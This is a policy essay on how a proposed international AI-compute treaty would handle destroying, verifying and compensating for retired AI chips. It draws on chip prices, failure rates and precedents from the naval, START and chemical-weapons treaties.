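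Old chips are holding their value unusually well. The H100 has lost less than half its launch price in four years, and the B200 sells for 58% more than at launch, according to figures from the data company Silicon Data cited in MPAK's *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin. ИИ-ускорители Nvidia B200 сейчас продаются дороже* (2026). These prices may not last. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, and Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* warns that a glut can make used prices collapse rather than fall gradually.

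Export controls push chip prices much higher in China. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported that A100 servers had tripled in price by June 2026, to as much as $82,000. By November, sellers in Shenzhen were openly offering servers with Blackwell B300 chips for up to $3.4 million. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) puts that at five to six times the American price. If a treaty left similar price gaps between countries, an owner could earn far more by selling a "scrapped" chip to a smuggler than by handing it in.

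Even a broken chip has some value to a smuggler. An accelerator can fail because of a damaged connector or a cheap power component while its processor and memory still work. A technician can often use parts from two broken servers to build one that runs.

### Article V, paragraph 7

The draft by Scher and colleagues closes this gap with a short paragraph that has four rules:

- Broken, defective, surplus and otherwise retired chips count as working chips until the treaty body has arranged certification of their destruction.
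- No state may destroy chips without oversight.
- The destruction must follow a method that the treaty body has approved, and a certificate must record it.
- Nobody may salvage or resell components without the treaty body's express permission.

A treaty that limits chips has reason to forbid a state from destroying its own chips without supervision. Otherwise, the state could claim that any missing chip had been destroyed and offer a photograph of scrap metal as proof.

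The rule also affects small owners. A lab with 14 working H100s and four broken ones has 18 chips under the draft, so it exceeds the limit of 16 and must move them all to a declared facility. It could get back within the limit by having two of the broken chips certified as destroyed.

The treaty body would routinely have to certify the destruction of failed chips. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) gives an annual failure rate of about 9% for AI chips in data centres, which comes from Meta's report on training Llama 3. At that rate, about 1.7 million chips in a stock of 19 million would fail each year. If technicians could repair nine in ten, the treaty body would still have to certify the destruction of about 170,000 chips a year, or about 470 a day.

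The ban on salvage would make repairs more expensive, because operators often take parts from failed servers. The treaty body could give general permission to salvage fans, power supplies and metal frames, and require individual approval for processors, high-bandwidth memory and the boards that link accelerators. The draft leaves such details, including the approved methods of destruction, to an annex that has not been written yet.

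### Destroying a chip under supervision

Destroying a chip is easy, but an inspector has to be sure that it is the right one. An owner could put an H100's label on an A100, which costs about a third as much, and keep the H100. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. The inspector compares the part number, serial number and any glitter pattern with the register.
2. If the chip still works, it signs a fresh random number with its secret key.
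3. The owner destroys the chip straight away, in the same room and in front of the inspector, so that nobody can swap it after the check.
4. The inspector examines the fragments and takes a few for laboratory analysis.
5. The treaty body issues the certificate, removes the chip from the register and marks its key as retired. If anything signs with that key later, someone has copied the key or faked the destruction.

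The second step fails for a dead chip, so inspectors would have to rely on the markings, an X-ray of the package and the maker's records of what should be inside. They could also track the share of chips each owner hands in as dead. An owner who hands in 30% of a cluster in one year, when 9% is normal, may be hiding working chips, and inspectors should check more of that owner's scrap.

The destruction method has to ruin both the processor and its memory. In an H100, the processor is about eight square centimetres of silicon, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to it in the same package. Sawing the circuit board in half could leave both intact. Drilling through the processor would ruin it but might leave memory that a skilled workshop could reuse. Shredding the whole package into pieces a few millimetres wide would destroy both. Erasing data is a lesser concern because this type of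 memory loses its contents when the power goes off.

Checking and shredding old chips does not take long. If each chip took a technician half an hour, 250 technicians could destroy a million in a year.

### Ships, missiles and chemical weapons

Earlier treaties took much longer, mostly for reasons other than the destruction itself. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty made the United States, Britain, Japan and other naval powers give up dozens of large warships, which Scher and colleagues note it listed by name. Navies could sink a ship, break it up or convert it into a gunnery target. They had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make each ship unfit for combat and 18 months to finish scrapping it. But the treaty took effect only in August 1923, a year and a half after governments signed it, so the final deadline was three years after signature.

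The two deadlines would also suit chips, since owners could remove accelerators from their boards within days and shred them later. The treaty's rule for replacements is a worse model because it let a navy keep an old battleship until its successor was complete and then take another 18 months to scrap it. In 18 months with both old and new chips, an owner would have time for many training runs, so owners trading in chips should hand over the old ones before they receive the new ones or on the same day.

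The Washington treaty also let navies convert some ships to other uses. The United States and Japan each turned two unfinished warships into aircraft carriers, which were more important than battleships in World War II. If a chip treaty lets owners salvage parts from old chips, its drafters should consider what else those parts could be used for.

START I was signed in 1991 but didn't take effect until December 1994, because the Soviet Union had collapsed and left nuclear weapons in four countries. The two sides then had seven years to make their cuts. The United States chopped up old B-52 bombers and left the pieces in the open for 90 days so that Russian satellites could photograph them. For missiles on mobile launchers, inspectors could read each missile's unique production number before it was destroyed. Satellites couldn't help verify that chips had been shredded, so a chip treaty would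 depend on people and cameras at the site where the chips are destroyed.

START removed more than 4,000 warheads from each side's deployed forces but didn't require either side to dismantle them. It focused on missiles, launchers and bombers, which are easier to verify. The equivalent for AI would be to destroy the boards and switches that link chips, but not the chips themselves. This would be a weaker measure, because a factory can make new boards much more easily than new processors.

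Chemical weapons had the longest delays. The convention took effect in 1997 and gave members ten years to destroy their stockpiles, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, 11 years after the extended deadline. Both countries had to build special plants to destroy poison gas safely, and in the United States local opposition and environmental permits slowed the work. Shredding chips doesn't require such plants, so delays are more likely to come from ratification, disputes about compensation and owners who don't want to give up valuable property.

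### The price of one million H100-equivalents

Buying one million H100-equivalents, 5% of the stock at the end of 2025, would cost $22 billion to $27 billion at Compute Exchange's prices for used H100s, or $15 billion to $20 billion at HOBI's lower prices. The seller of the eBay cluster wants roughly $19,400 per H100-equivalent, near the top of HOBI's range. That price includes the racks and host processors, and counts the cluster's 9,600 A100s as about 3,070 H100s. Even $27 billion is less than 3% of what Epoch AI expects companies to spend on AI chips and data centres in 2026.

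The actual cost could be quite different, because a purchase this large would change market prices. The purchase would be about four to six times the value that Standard Mobile Company gives for all the chips displaced in two years. A treaty could also lower prices by banning the large training jobs that some owners bought their chips for, or raise them by limiting production. A formula based on prices before the negotiations began would avoid some of the disputes over price and stop speculators from buying chips to sell to the government.

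Owners and governments would disagree about how to value the chips. An H100 bought for $31,000 three years ago has a book value of $15,500 if the company writes it off evenly over six years. Its resale price is about $7,000 to $11,000 higher, and a year of rental income could exceed the book value. In the United States, compensation for seized property is normally its fair market value, which favours the owner while prices are high. McNulty argues that even lenders find it hard to value a working cluster they have financed, because its worth depends on how well it runs and on the staff who maintain it.

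If lenders have a claim on a cluster, a government that ordered its destruction would have to settle with them as well as the owner. In June 2025, for example, xAI arranged $5 billion of debt that lets the lenders take over its Memphis cluster and rent it out if xAI doesn't pay. Where loan terms forbid a sale, national law would have to override them.

Giving owners new chips in exchange for old ones might cost less than paying them cash. About 400,000 chips with the speed of a B200 would replace one million H100s. They would cost $14.8 billion at the $37,000 average that Epoch AI used for early Blackwells, or about $17.5 billion at Stoa's displayed price of $43,860. The new chips would also use less electricity, about 480 megawatts instead of 700. But owners would need new servers and often new cooling, and link-restricted chips are unlikely to be on sale before mid-2028. A trade-in also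 leaves total computing capacity unchanged, so it only protects against a state leaving the treaty if the new chips' link limits hold.

Owners should also receive some payment for broken chips. If payments covered only working chips, a repair shop could buy a dead H100 from its owner for a few hundred dollars.

### Whether to destroy working chips

The case for destroying chips is that it gives other governments more time to respond if a treaty fails. A state that leaves the treaty can start training within days or months if its chips are in storage or under inspection, but it must first obtain new ones if it has destroyed them. One million H100s could perform 10²⁷ operations, the most permissive training limit in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, in about 29 days.

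How much time destroying old chips would gain depends on how fast new ones are produced. Google alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, a rate that would replace a million in less than seven weeks. Destroying old chips while production continues at that rate would achieve very little. It makes much more sense alongside a production limit, which MIRI's draft allows for the same reason.

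Destroying old chips also eliminates computing capacity that a link cap is meant to preserve. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, keeps older chips useful. In its comparison, the cheapest suitable open model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a similar closed one. Many of these open models can run inside a single pod.

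Scher and colleagues don't generally ask states to destroy working chips. They consider monitored facilities the only feasible alternative to destroying all existing stocks, because current chips have such weak security. Gathering chips in a few places would also make it easier for other states to disable them if a government broke the agreement. For large data centres, monitoring seems better than destruction, since owners lose less and governments would find it easier to join. Destruction is more suitable for surplus chips, broken chips and small clusters that inspectors can't visit often.

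If a treaty did require large cuts, countries would have to decide how to share them. Based on Epoch AI's estimated shares, the United States had roughly 14.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and China had 2 million. If each country destroyed a million, China would lose half its capacity and the United States 7%. If each destroyed the same percentage, the United States would keep its sevenfold lead. The Washington treaty addressed a similar problem by fixing the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan at a ratio of 5:5:3. Many Japanese officers resented the lower figure, and Japan withdrew at the end of 1936.

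Governments would also worry about giving up chips before others did. The Chemical Weapons Convention dealt with this by having members destroy their most dangerous weapons in stages, with 1% due within three years, 20% within five and 45% within seven. Each member could see the others comply before it gave up most of its own stock. Chip owners could complete similar stages in months if inspectors had already agreed on how many chips each country started with.
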